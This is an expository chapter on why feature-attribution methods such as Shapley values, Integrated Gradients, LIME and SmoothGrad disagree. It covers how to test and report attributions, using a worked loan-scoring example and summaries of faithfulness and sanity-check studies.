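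*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap equals the numerical error in the total, but errors in individual shares can cancel in that total. For example, take the model x1² − x2², explained at (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0). The exact shares are 1 and −1. Ten integration steps, with the gradient evaluated at the start of each step, give 0.9 and −0.9. Both shares are 10% too small in magnitude, but the completeness gap is zero.

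Comparing the individual shares with those from a longer run is therefore also useful. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for contributions from paths through a neural network, using a 512-step run as the standard. The completeness gap was below 1% of the output difference with very few steps. At 64 steps, the errors in individual contributions were at most 1% of a typical contribution.

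### Sampling error

The completeness gap doesn't reveal sampling error in Shapley values estimated from random orders. In the running model, every order gives the loan a share of either −0.4 or 0.6, and the two shares add up to 0.6 in both cases, so they also add up to 0.6 when averaged over any number of orders. Yet an average over ten random orders makes the loan's share negative 17% of the time and exactly zero 21% of the time. With 100 orders, it is still negative about 2% of the time.

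KernelSHAP has the same weakness because it forces the shares to add up. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations whose sums were correct to within rounding error, and points out that correct sums don't show whether the explanations are stable.

Sampling error shows up when you run the method several times with different seeds, the numbers that determine the software's random draws. A larger sample is also worth trying, because repeated runs can't reveal a bias they all share. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. It suggests stopping when the largest standard deviation is about 1% of the difference between the largest and smallest Shapley values. In the running model, that would take about 15,600 random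 orders, although with only two features, calculating both orders exactly is much easier. The package *shapr* applies a similar rule to the median over all the explained predictions, so up to half of them may miss the target.

Some models allow exact calculations. Thackshanaramana ran TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for decision trees, ten times on the same input and got the same result each time.

### Sensitivity to seeds and settings

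*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), an early systematic study, explained four image classifiers' predictions for 1,735 photographs, changing one setting at a time. LIME's maps changed with the seed and the number of samples. SmoothGrad's maps looked stable between 50 and 800 samples, but their individual pixel values still varied.

Occlusion maps depended heavily on patch size. The researchers put a tennis ball on a black background and covered parts of the image with square patches. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced blank maps, because covering so little of the ball hardly changed the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the highlighted area bigger than the ball.

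Bansal and colleagues also scored the maps by adding the top-ranked pixels to a blank image and recording how fast the class score rose. For LIME, changing the number of image segments made the maps' scores vary 130 times as much as changing the seed did. They also tested a method that searches for the smallest region to blur. Compared with changing the seed, changing the blur strength made this method's scores vary about 17 times as much, and changing the number of search steps made them vary 74 times as much.

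They treat all of these as arbitrary settings that ideally should not affect an explanation. That is right for seeds, and more samples or search steps should make the result converge. But more computation will not make explanations from two patch sizes agree, because the patch sizes define different features. Changing the blur also changes the removal rule. An analyst has to choose the patch size and blur to suit the question.

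In newer work, the choice of reference data is a large source of instability. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained a neural network that predicts whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments. They ran KernelSHAP five times for each of 9,000 borrowers, each time with a new reference set of 100 people. For 68% of the borrowers, the top feature wasn't the same in all five runs. On two smaller datasets, the figures were 8% and 11%. For the 9,000 borrowers, two runs gave different sets of top three features 49% of the time with 100 reference people and 19% of the time with 1,600.

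Patel found KernelSHAP much more stable than Hwang and colleagues did. For a random forest that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997, compared with 0.944 for LIME. The two studies used different models and data, but Patel also seems to have used the same 40 reference people in every run, which removes one source of variation. That variation is error if the reference people are a random sample meant to represent the whole dataset. If the analyst chose them deliberately, replacing them with other people makes a different comparison.

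Replacing the dataset with 100 cluster centres can make SHAP more stable, but the result may still be wrong. When Hwang and colleagues explained a decision tree this way, the top three features differed from those calculated with the full training data in 89% of comparisons. When they used 100 randomly chosen people instead, the top three differed in 6%.

The rerun noise is also useful for judging the size of other differences. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before giving it to the random forest. The typical change in age's SHAP value was between 2.4 and 59 times the rerun noise, depending on the bands. LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than its own noise in only two of six cases, both with the widest bands. Most people's predicted class stayed the same. Two teams that store age differently may therefore disagree because they aren't using quite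 the same features.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents (2026)* summarises repeated LIME runs by the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs. Rank correlation can miss important changes in the scores. In Patel's experiment with age bands, the scores changed substantially but the rankings hardly did. In the experiment with borrowers, the rankings changed a lot even though the scores changed little, probably because several features had similar scores. It is best to compare both scores and rankings, and to give little weight to two nearly tied features swapping places.

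### Checking the other choices

Most of the remaining settings can be checked by reading the code. The two lists may be for different classes, one may be for a logit and the other for a probability, or one may show absolute values. If one analyst scored pixels and the other scored patches, adding up the Integrated Gradients values of a patch's pixels gives the patch's attribution. For Shapley values, it is safer to recompute them with patches as the features, since grouping pixels can change how the total is divided.

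You can't always tell from a method's name whether its scores are slopes. Patel switched off LIME's default binning, so each coefficient for a numerical feature was a slope per standard deviation of that feature.

When comparing methods that switch features on and off, an analyst can hold the reference and removal rule constant. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, show that occlusion, Shapley values, LIME and several other methods all take the model's outputs with different features switched on and off, and multiply them by different weights. If there are only a few features, the analyst can save these outputs once and apply each method's weights to them. Any remaining difference must come from the weights.

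### The running model under every method

The table below compares each result with the result of a method that differs in one choice. It includes RISE, a method for images. In the form Lin and colleagues analyse, RISE averages the model's output over all combinations in which a feature is on.

| Method | Loan | Payment record | Compare with | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (KernelSHAP) | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | – |
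| Integrated Gradients | −0.067 | 0.667 | Shapley values | the loan gets a third of the interaction, not half |
| Integrated Gradients, ten starting points | −0.115 | 0.57 | Integrated Gradients | too few points |
| Pure effects | −0.4 | 0 | Shapley values | neither feature gets any of the interaction |
| Occlusion (full effects) | 0.6 | 1.0 | Shapley values | both features get all of the interaction |
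| LIME, equal weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | KernelSHAP | weights on the copies, which make no difference here |
| LIME, with halving | 0.27 | 0.67 | LIME, equal weights | closer copies count more |
| LIME, four bins and a wide kernel | −0.03 | 0.29 | LIME, equal weights | "on" and "off" are ranges of values |
| RISE | 0.1 | 0.3 | LIME, equal weights | no subtraction of the average output with the feature off |
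| Gradient × Input | 0.6 | 2 | Integrated Gradients | slopes at the input only |
| Gradient | 0.6 | 2 | Gradient × Input | no multiplication by the features' values, which are both 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.85 | 2 | Gradient | slopes averaged over noisy copies |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | 0.85 | 2 | SmoothGrad | a fit to outputs, which gives the same result here |

If two methods differ only in how much of the interaction they give a feature, their values for that feature can't differ by more than the interaction itself, which is 1.0 here. The gradient for the payment record is 2, which is 1.5 more than the Shapley value, so the analyst should look for another difference. In this case, the gradient is a slope, while the Shapley value is a share of the model's output.

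Some of the agreement in the table is accidental and could disappear with more features or a different input.

To compare two methods that differ in several ways, you can change one choice at a time. Between SmoothGrad and Shapley values, removing the noise lowers the loan's score from 0.85 to 0.6, multiplying by the feature's value leaves it at 0.6, taking the slopes from the whole line lowers it to −0.067, and using an equal split raises it to 0.1. Most of the gap comes from where the methods measure the slopes. The amount due to each choice can depend on the order of the changes, which is the same problem that makes attributions ambiguous.

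### Estimating interactions in larger models

If a gap remains after all the checks, measuring the interactions will show whether they are large enough to explain it. The earlier test for an interaction between two features works for any pair, i and j. One calculates

v(i,j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

with every other feature at its reference value. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, so testing them all may be slow. This test also misses interactions that need a third feature. In the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the desk and lamp have no interaction when the book is absent. When the book is present, the same calculation gives 5 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 2. It is therefore worth testing each pair twice, once with the other features off and once with them on.

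Comparing each feature's effect when added first (its pure effect) with its effect when added last (its full effect) takes fewer runs of the model. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the difference is the sum of all the interactions that include the feature. For 100 features, this takes 202 runs. An analyst could then pick the ten features with the largest differences and test each of their 45 pairs by adding it first and adding it last, which takes another 90 runs.

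This comparison misses interactions that cancel, as in the earlier example x1·x2·(1 − x3), where x1 has an effect of 1 when added after x2 and before x3. Without interactions, a feature has the same effect in every order. Software that estimates Shapley values from random orders already calculates the effects in each order it samples, so it makes sense to save them and look at their spread as well as their average.

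If the removal rule uses random draws, all four outputs in a pair test should use the same draws. With separate draws, the result's standard deviation is twice that of a single output, which can easily hide a small interaction.

On/off tests also miss interactions that appear only at points between the reference and the input, as with the earlier function x1·(1 − x1)·x2. For smooth models, Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients twice, can detect them. It gives the interaction between x1 and x2 a value of about 0.028 instead of zero. Sarpong and Commey note that the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of steps, so 50 steps along the line require 2,500 evaluations.

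## Testing an attribution against the model

When two exact attributions disagree, one might try to choose between them by changing a feature, running the model, and checking which attribution matches the result. In the running model, x1·x2² − 0.4·x1, Integrated Gradients gives the loan a share of −0.067. But raising the loan slightly at (1, 1) raises the output at a rate of 0.6, so the share seems to have the wrong sign.

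Returning both features to the reference instead favors the two shares, which add up to exactly the effect of that change. The slopes, as shown earlier, greatly overestimate it. Tests like these can expose an attribution that was miscalculated or has little to do with the model. But when two correct attributions answer different questions, tests can't determine which is better, because the result depends on which changes someone chooses to try.

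### What shares reveal about behaviour near the input

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove that the loan's misleading sign is an example of a general problem. Suppose a user sees only an attribution and wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases near the input. The user may apply any rule to the attribution, including one that involves chance. The theorem has three assumptions:

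- The method is complete, and in an additive model it gives each feature a share that depends only on that feature's own term. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent draws both qualify.
- The feature is continuous, and at least some of its reference values lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include some that behave in either of the two ways inside the neighbourhood and are made of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions.

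The theorem shows that the rule's lowest success rate on any rising model and its lowest success rate on any falling model add up to at most 100%. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 50% on each, which also adds up to 100%. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as responding to the feature and not responding at all.

A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the input be 1, the reference be 0 and the neighbourhood be the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then follows 2 − x. Both models return 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness requires x to receive a share of 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly from 1 increases the first model's output and lowers the second's.

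The share can also change when the model's behaviour near the input does not. If we change the first model only below 0.9, so that it starts from 5 at x = 0, the share becomes 1 − 5 = −4. The general proof uses a model with the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and a straight piece outside it, whose slope can be set to give the share any value. For several features, the model is a sum of one such term per feature.

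The models in the proof are therefore additive, and all complete and linear methods give the same attributions for them. This means the theorem isn't about how to divide interactions, and switching from Integrated Gradients to Shapley values doesn't help. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but satisfying them guarantees nothing about local behaviour. Contrary to Sarpong and Commey's description, the theorem doesn't show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves a separate result of that kind, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete together.

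*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a different mistake by treating the theorem as the unsurprising fact that a linear formula can't capture a very complicated model. The theorem also applies to simple models, such as the falling model above, which has a single bend.

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with the gradient, which does show whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. Their result is also more specific than the earlier no-free-lunch theorem, which guarantees a failure in some neighbourhood, but not necessarily the one around the input.

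### Simple polynomials and trained networks

Because a worst-case result may not matter on average, Bilodeau and colleagues also study the one-feature models a·x^n − x, where n is at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at x = 1 using references for which x^n averages between 1/2 and 1. The feature's share then has a different sign from the slope for 25% to 50% of the models.

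For example, let n be 2 and spread the references evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, so that x² averages 0.75. The share is 0.25·a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive whenever a is above 0.5. The signs differ for every a in between, or about 31% of the models. (The proof also needs the references to average zero, as they do here, but the published statement leaves this condition out.)

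Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks with different seeds and explained 20 test inputs. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the true answers, they ran the network on 20 copies of the input, changing the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

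SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the reference was all zeros than when it was each feature's minimum, but often neither reference did much better than guessing. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did far better than chance, but not reliably. The version of LIME in this experiment fits a line to noisy copies of the input, like the C-LIME described earlier, so all three methods measure slopes.

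On images, every method, including the gradient, performed close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are simpler, which makes the slope at one point a better guide to the surrounding region. The image test was also hard because it involved single pixels, while the SHAP software blocked out whole groups of them.

### Two replies, and a more direct approach

One objection to the theorem is that it describes how a rule performs on the worst model in a very large class. It doesn't show that a typical SHAP user is wrong half the time, and someone who knows that a model is nearly linear can learn a lot from its shares. Knowing only that the slopes are bounded isn't enough, because the proof still works for models within that bound. The results for the polynomials and the trained networks weaken the objection further, although eight datasets can't show what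 happens in general.

The other reply is that the loan's −0.067 is part of an explanation of why (1, 1) scores higher than (0, 0), and was never a prediction about a slightly larger loan. This is a good defence of the methods, but not of how people use them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's outcome. But changing the first one-dimensional model only below 0.9 moved the share from 1 to −4 without affecting the model's behaviour near the input, and a similar change could make the share zero.

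They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. In the running example, an applicant who wants to know how a slightly larger loan, or paying the loan off, would affect the score can enter the new amount and compare the scores.

For larger questions, random queries come with a guarantee. Suppose the output is flat near the input except perhaps for a bump of height ε, and its slope never exceeds L. The bump must then be about 2ε/L wide, so a random query within a range of length δ hits it with probability of about 2ε/(L·δ). After n queries, the chance of having found it is

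1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

and a flat model never triggers a false alarm. With a slope limit of 1, a range of 0.05 and a bump of 0.01, each query succeeds 40% of the time, so five queries are enough to exceed 90%. The cost grows exponentially when several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, need roughly 20,000 queries.

Querying the model directly is often practical for one important question, but it doesn't replace attribution altogether. A query needs a specific question, which someone looking for an unexpected fault may not have yet. They can use an attribution to choose which features to change, then run the model to check whether those features matter.

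### Infidelity

Researchers usually want to score a whole attribution instead of using it to answer one question. They call an attribution faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour, and they have proposed many measures of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) breaks eight of these measures into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the attribution's favour, and how to combine the results.

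Infidelity makes these choices especially easy to see. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average of

[φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

where φ is the attribution, I is the change made to the input, and φ·I multiplies each score by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Lower is better. Someone still has to choose the distribution of I. For the running model, three reasonable choices give:

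| Change to the input | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features return to 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| One feature, chosen at random, returns to 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One feature, chosen at random, falls by 0.01 (errors × 10,000) | 1.24 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

A different method scores best in each row. Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds for any model. If the test always returns the input to one reference, every complete method is optimal. If it changes single features by a tiny amount, the gradient is optimal, and if it sets single features to zero, occlusion is. If it switches off sets of features with the weights used in KernelSHAP, the Shapley values are optimal.

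These results can help unify existing methods and design new ones, but they also mean that an infidelity score is uninformative unless the test changes inputs in the ways that matter to the user. For example, an evaluator who always alters inputs the way SHAP does will find that SHAP is the most faithful method.

The same work defines max-sensitivity, the largest change in an attribution under small changes to the input. An explanation that gives the same scores to every input is perfect by this measure but useless, so stability can't be the only goal. Yeh and colleagues found that a moderate amount of smoothing, as in SmoothGrad, usually lowered both max-sensitivity and infidelity.

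### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, the most popular tests are deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and records how fast the class score falls. Insertion starts from a blank image, restores the pixels in the same order and records how fast the score rises. Both tests summarize the resulting score curve by the area under it.

These tests use only the order of the features. In the running model, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, the gradient and occlusion all rank the payment record above the loan, so all four get identical scores even though they disagree on the sign of the loan's attribution.

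Deletion tests also need a replacement for the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using one image classifier and over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. They also prove that the replacement matters even for linear models. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal if the test sets features to zero, whereas the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if it adds noise.

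The earlier investment model, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, shows why. With £20,000 in the first investment and £500 in the second, setting the first to zero changes the output more than setting the second to zero. But a small amount of noise changes the output nearly ten times as much when added to the second investment as when added to the first. Testing with zeros therefore favours attributions that measure shares, and testing with noise favours those that measure slopes. Neither type of attribution is wrong about the model.

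Insertion gave much more stable rankings across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because most of the insertion score came from images so incomplete that they looked nothing like the training data. They think maps score well mainly by quickly making the image look normal again. They also found that replacements that removed more information tended to produce less natural images. Their own replacement, an image generated so that the classifier detects no features in it, improves this trade-off but has to be made separately for each model.

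Tests on text have similar problems. A test that removes words in proportion to their scores will remove different amounts of text for methods whose scores are distributed differently. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can penalise some methods unfairly, and adjusts the scores for the amount of information expected to remain. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some perturbation tests work so much like LIME that they may mostly measure how similar an explanation is to the test.

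### Removing features and retraining

A falling score in the deletion test may mean that the removed pixels mattered, or only that the classifier was never trained on images with pixels removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to distinguish these explanations. It replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

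On ImageNet, a standard network was right 76.7% of the time. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Retraining therefore recovered about five sixths of the lost accuracy, which suggests that most of the original drop occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the network, not because information was lost.

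In the full experiment on three image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient. Two variants of SmoothGrad, which square the noisy gradients before averaging them or take their variance, did much better.

These are bad results for common methods, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is a different model and may learn to use pixels that the original ignored. If two features carry the same information, removing one doesn't reduce the retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on it entirely. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and recommend looking at several levels of removal to detect redundancy. ROAR measures how much information about the right answer the top-ranked pixels contain across a dataset, so a lender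 can't use it to check whether one applicant's attribution is correct.

Remove-and-retrain also gives better scores to maps that highlight one solid region than to maps that highlight scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, neither of which uses the model. A retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when scattered pixels were removed, but only 28% when a single rectangle was removed, because neighbouring pixels no longer filled the gaps.

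Song and colleagues blurred the attribution maps. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later test designed to fix some of ROAR's problems. A method can therefore rank higher on these tests just by producing blurrier maps.

### Randomising the weights

A more modest check is to test whether the attribution depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues compared a trained network's attributions with those it gave after they replaced its weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time. They also compared them with attributions from a network trained on shuffled labels, which can't learn anything true about the classes. If the attributions hardly change in either test,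 they can't be showing how the trained network tells the classes apart.

Guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps were independent of the model's weights and training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Both methods alter the slopes while passing them back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight check with eight methods and found that every one that leaves the slopes unaltered responded to random weights.

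*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the data. When images contained several objects and the label depended on only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. When an image contains just one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to its outline, so similar maps are weaker evidence of a problem with the method.

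The comparison in this check requires no reference or removal rule, so it treats slopes and shares more fairly than the other checks do. It is also much easier to pass. Suppose we replace the running model's coefficients, 1 and −0.4, with 0.3 and 0.7. The Shapley values change from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.85, 0.15), Integrated Gradients from (−0.067, 0.667) to (0.8, 0.2), and the gradient from (0.6, 2) to (1, 0.6). All three attributions change, so all three methods pass, and the check doesn't help us choose between them.

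### Models with known answers

Someone who builds a model from a formula can work out what the attribution should be. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of such tests, argues that without known answers, most measures give only a rough idea of how a method compares with others. Working out the correct attribution is straightforward for additive models, but when features interact, the test's designer has to decide what counts as correct.

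In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) avoid dividing interactions among features. Their models are sums of terms, some of which depend on several features. They group features that appear in the same term, merge groups that overlap, and compare only each group's total attribution with the total of its terms. In the running model, the loan and the payment record form a single group, so the test requires only that their shares add up to 0.6. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both pass, but so would any other pair of shares with that sum, such as 50 and −49.4.

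One study tested five methods on 2,000 artificial formulas and on models trained on housing, criminal justice, credit and handwritten digit data. SHAP was the most accurate on all the real datasets. On the three tabular datasets, its error was at most 0.003, on a scale where 0 means the explanation points in the same direction as the correct one and 1 means the two are at right angles. LIME's error ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. For every method, errors on the artificial formulas grew with the number of features and the number and size of the interactions.

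Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the methods eventually fail, especially when features interact. That seems too harsh on SHAP. Exact Shapley values with independent draws satisfy completeness and linearity, so each group's shares must add up to the change in that group's terms, however large the interactions are. SHAP's growing errors must therefore come mainly from estimation, and a larger sample should reduce them.

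The test is also unfair to LIME, because it multiplies LIME's coefficients by the features' values and compares the results with whole terms. For the term x² at x = 1, the correct slope of 2 gives 2 × 1 = 2, which counts as an error because the term's value is 1. A version of SHAP that uses fitting draws also did worse than ordinary SHAP. This surprised the researchers, but fitting draws spread credit to correlated features, and in the known answer, credit for each term goes only to the features in its formula.

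These tests are most useful for finding mistakes. If software that should compute Shapley values gives the wrong attributions for an additive formula, it has a bug or used too few samples. Software that passes on a formula may still fail on a large network, where sampling is harder and nobody knows the interactions.

### When the tests disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined the tests themselves. They trained one network on small photographs and evaluated four attribution methods, along with an edge detector that doesn't use the network. One test removed the highest-ranked pixels first, so the network's score should fall quickly if the map is good. Another removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, so the score should fall slowly. The second test largely reversed the ranking of methods from the first. In the first, either Gradient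 × Input or SHAP did best, depending on what replaced the removed pixels. In the second, the edge detector and Deep Taylor did best, SHAP came third and Gradient × Input came last.

This is partly because edge detectors give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Another reason is that SHAP and Gradient × Input produce negative scores, so the pixels they rank lowest are those that count against the class rather than those that are irrelevant to it.

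A third test changed one pixel at a time and correlated the drop in the class score with the pixel's attribution. Across images, its results had correlations of 0 to 0.34 with the first test's results and slightly negative correlations with the second's. Even two versions of the first test, one using the average colour and the other random colours, correlated only moderately, at 0.57 to 0.77.

The rankings also varied from one image to the next. On a scale where 1 means the ranking of methods is the same for every image and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance, the most consistent test scored 0.48. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A method that ranks higher on average may therefore produce the worse map for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and dataset, and they present their results as a warning about what can happen,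 not an estimate of how often it does.

More data wouldn't remove every conflict. Suppose a model gives 3 points to anyone who has a job, savings, or both, and 1 more point for an old bank account. An applicant who has all three gets 4 points, and we may name only one feature as the reason. One common measure, sufficiency, keeps the named feature and removes the rest. The job alone preserves 3 of the 4 points and the account only 1, so the job is a better reason than the account. Another measure, comprehensiveness, removes the named feature and keeps the rest. Without the job the score is still 4 because of the savings, but without the account it falls to 3, so the account is the better reason.

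Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two in this way. They argue that such measures test different claims someone might use an explanation to make, rather than giving noisy estimates of one underlying quantity. Calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify which of these claims is meant.

Researchers haven't settled on a better standard. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method for images, still evaluates it mainly with deletion, insertion and related tests. These scores can show that a method does well under a stated removal rule, but they aren't enough to show that it is the most faithful method.

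Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing a faithfulness measure according to what the explanation is for, and their main example shows how easily this can become circular. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons for a loan refusal by their Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues construct a measure that ranks lists of reasons of a given length exactly as this procedure does. The procedure therefore gets the best possible score on that measure for any model, so the score is no evidence that the bank has picked the right reasons. For the score to count as evidence, the bank would have to show that the measure matches the legal requirement that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

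## What to report and do when disagreement remains

Suppose two analysts have run all the checks and still disagree about the loan in the running model, x1·x2² − 0.4·x1. Shapley values assign 0.1 to x1, while Integrated Gradients assigns it −0.067. Both numbers are exact, and no test of the model can settle how to divide the interaction. The analysts can still report the interaction undivided, narrow the comparison, make weaker claims, combine the methods, or change the model.

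### Reporting the interaction itself

For the running model, the analysts could report three numbers instead of two: −0.4 for the loan alone, 0 for the payment record alone, and +1.0 for the interaction between them, which add up to 0.6. Anyone who uses the same reference and removal rule gets the same three numbers from the model's four on/off outputs. Readers who prefer to split the interaction equally can calculate the Shapley values from these numbers, but not Integrated Gradients, which also depends on the model's behaviour between the reference and the input.

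The three numbers are also easy to explain. A full loan hurts someone who never pays bills on time and helps someone who always does. You can check each effect with a single change to the model's input, which you can't do for a Shapley value.

The main drawback is length, since a model with ten features has 10 main effects and up to 1,013 interactions. Analysts can list the few largest interactions and give the sum of the rest, preferably along with the sum of their absolute values, because large positive and negative interactions may cancel.

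Reporting interactions still leaves a choice of method. Applying Integrated Gradients twice, as *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* does, gives the payment record alone 0.444 instead of 0. The on/off numbers are easier to defend to an applicant because they come directly from scores the model would give.

With more features, a picture of the interactions may help. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* draws each feature as a point and each interaction as a line, with thicker lines for stronger interactions. In a model of house prices in Taipei, three randomly chosen houses had different attributions but similar pictures. Distance to the nearest metro station, the number of nearby shops and latitude seemed to act jointly for all three. Three houses are too few to show that this holds across the dataset.

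### Comparing the input with a narrower group

Interactions often shrink when the analyst compares an input only with similar ones. In the earlier model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, x2 is either 1 or −1. The first term is 3·x1 when x2 = 1 and −3·x1 when x2 = −1, so among inputs with the same x2 there is no interaction to divide between x1 and x2.

GRANITE, the algorithm that Herbinger and colleagues propose, looks for such groups automatically:

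1. For every pair of inputs in a sample and every feature, run the model on one input with that feature's value copied from the other.
2. Use these outputs to calculate each feature's pure and full effects, and measure the gap between them.
3. Try splitting the data at up to 40 values of each feature. Recalculate the effects on each side using only the inputs on that side, and keep the split that leaves the smallest total gap.
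4. Repeat this within each group until the groups reach a minimum size or the number of successive splits reaches a limit. Then undo any splits that helped too little.

The gap consists entirely of interactions, by the theorem described earlier. Reducing it also brings Shapley values closer to the pure and full effects.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bike rentals, with ten features describing the time and the weather. Averages over all the data hide the fact that rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Splitting by working day and hour removed most of the gap, and the results were similar for three kinds of model:

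| Model | Gap left with 2 groups | With up to 4 groups | With up to 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |

When they instead used splits to reduce the gap between independent and fitting draws, 11% to 16% of the gap remained with up to eight groups. These percentages don't measure disagreement between methods such as SHAP and LIME, which can differ for other reasons.

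The running model shows what a narrower comparison costs. Suppose the lender compares the applicant at (1, 1) with somebody who has no loan and pays at least some of their bills on time:

| Bills the other person pays on time | Loan alone | Interaction | Possible shares for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| 50% | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.15 to 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.6 |
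| 90% | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.41 to 0.6 |

If the comparison is at 80% or above, the loan helps however we divide the interaction. But the lender is now asking a different question, and the payment record looks less important partly because both people have good records. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a split could get quite different explanations, since the lender would compare them with different groups.

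Herbinger and colleagues say that their algorithm works best when effects change abruptly, because smooth effects may need many groups. The model in the running example is smooth, so to get the interaction below 0.1, the lender would have to compare this applicant only with people who pay about 95% of their bills on time. Herbinger and colleagues suggest leaving interactions between pairs of features in place and splitting only to remove interactions among three or more. For the bike data, this took one split, by working day, and left an interaction between hour and temperature that can be shown on a chart. They used 1,000 inputs because the algorithm's memory use grows with the square of the sample size.

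### Stating only what the explanations agree on

Another option is to report only the conclusions that every reasonable explanation supports. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Partial Order in Chaos* for a different kind of disagreement, between models that fit the same data about equally well. They keep the attribution method fixed and consider all models of a given type whose error is below some limit. They report the sign of a feature's attribution only if it is the same in all these models, and rank one feature above another only if that order holds in all of them. The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of features unranked.

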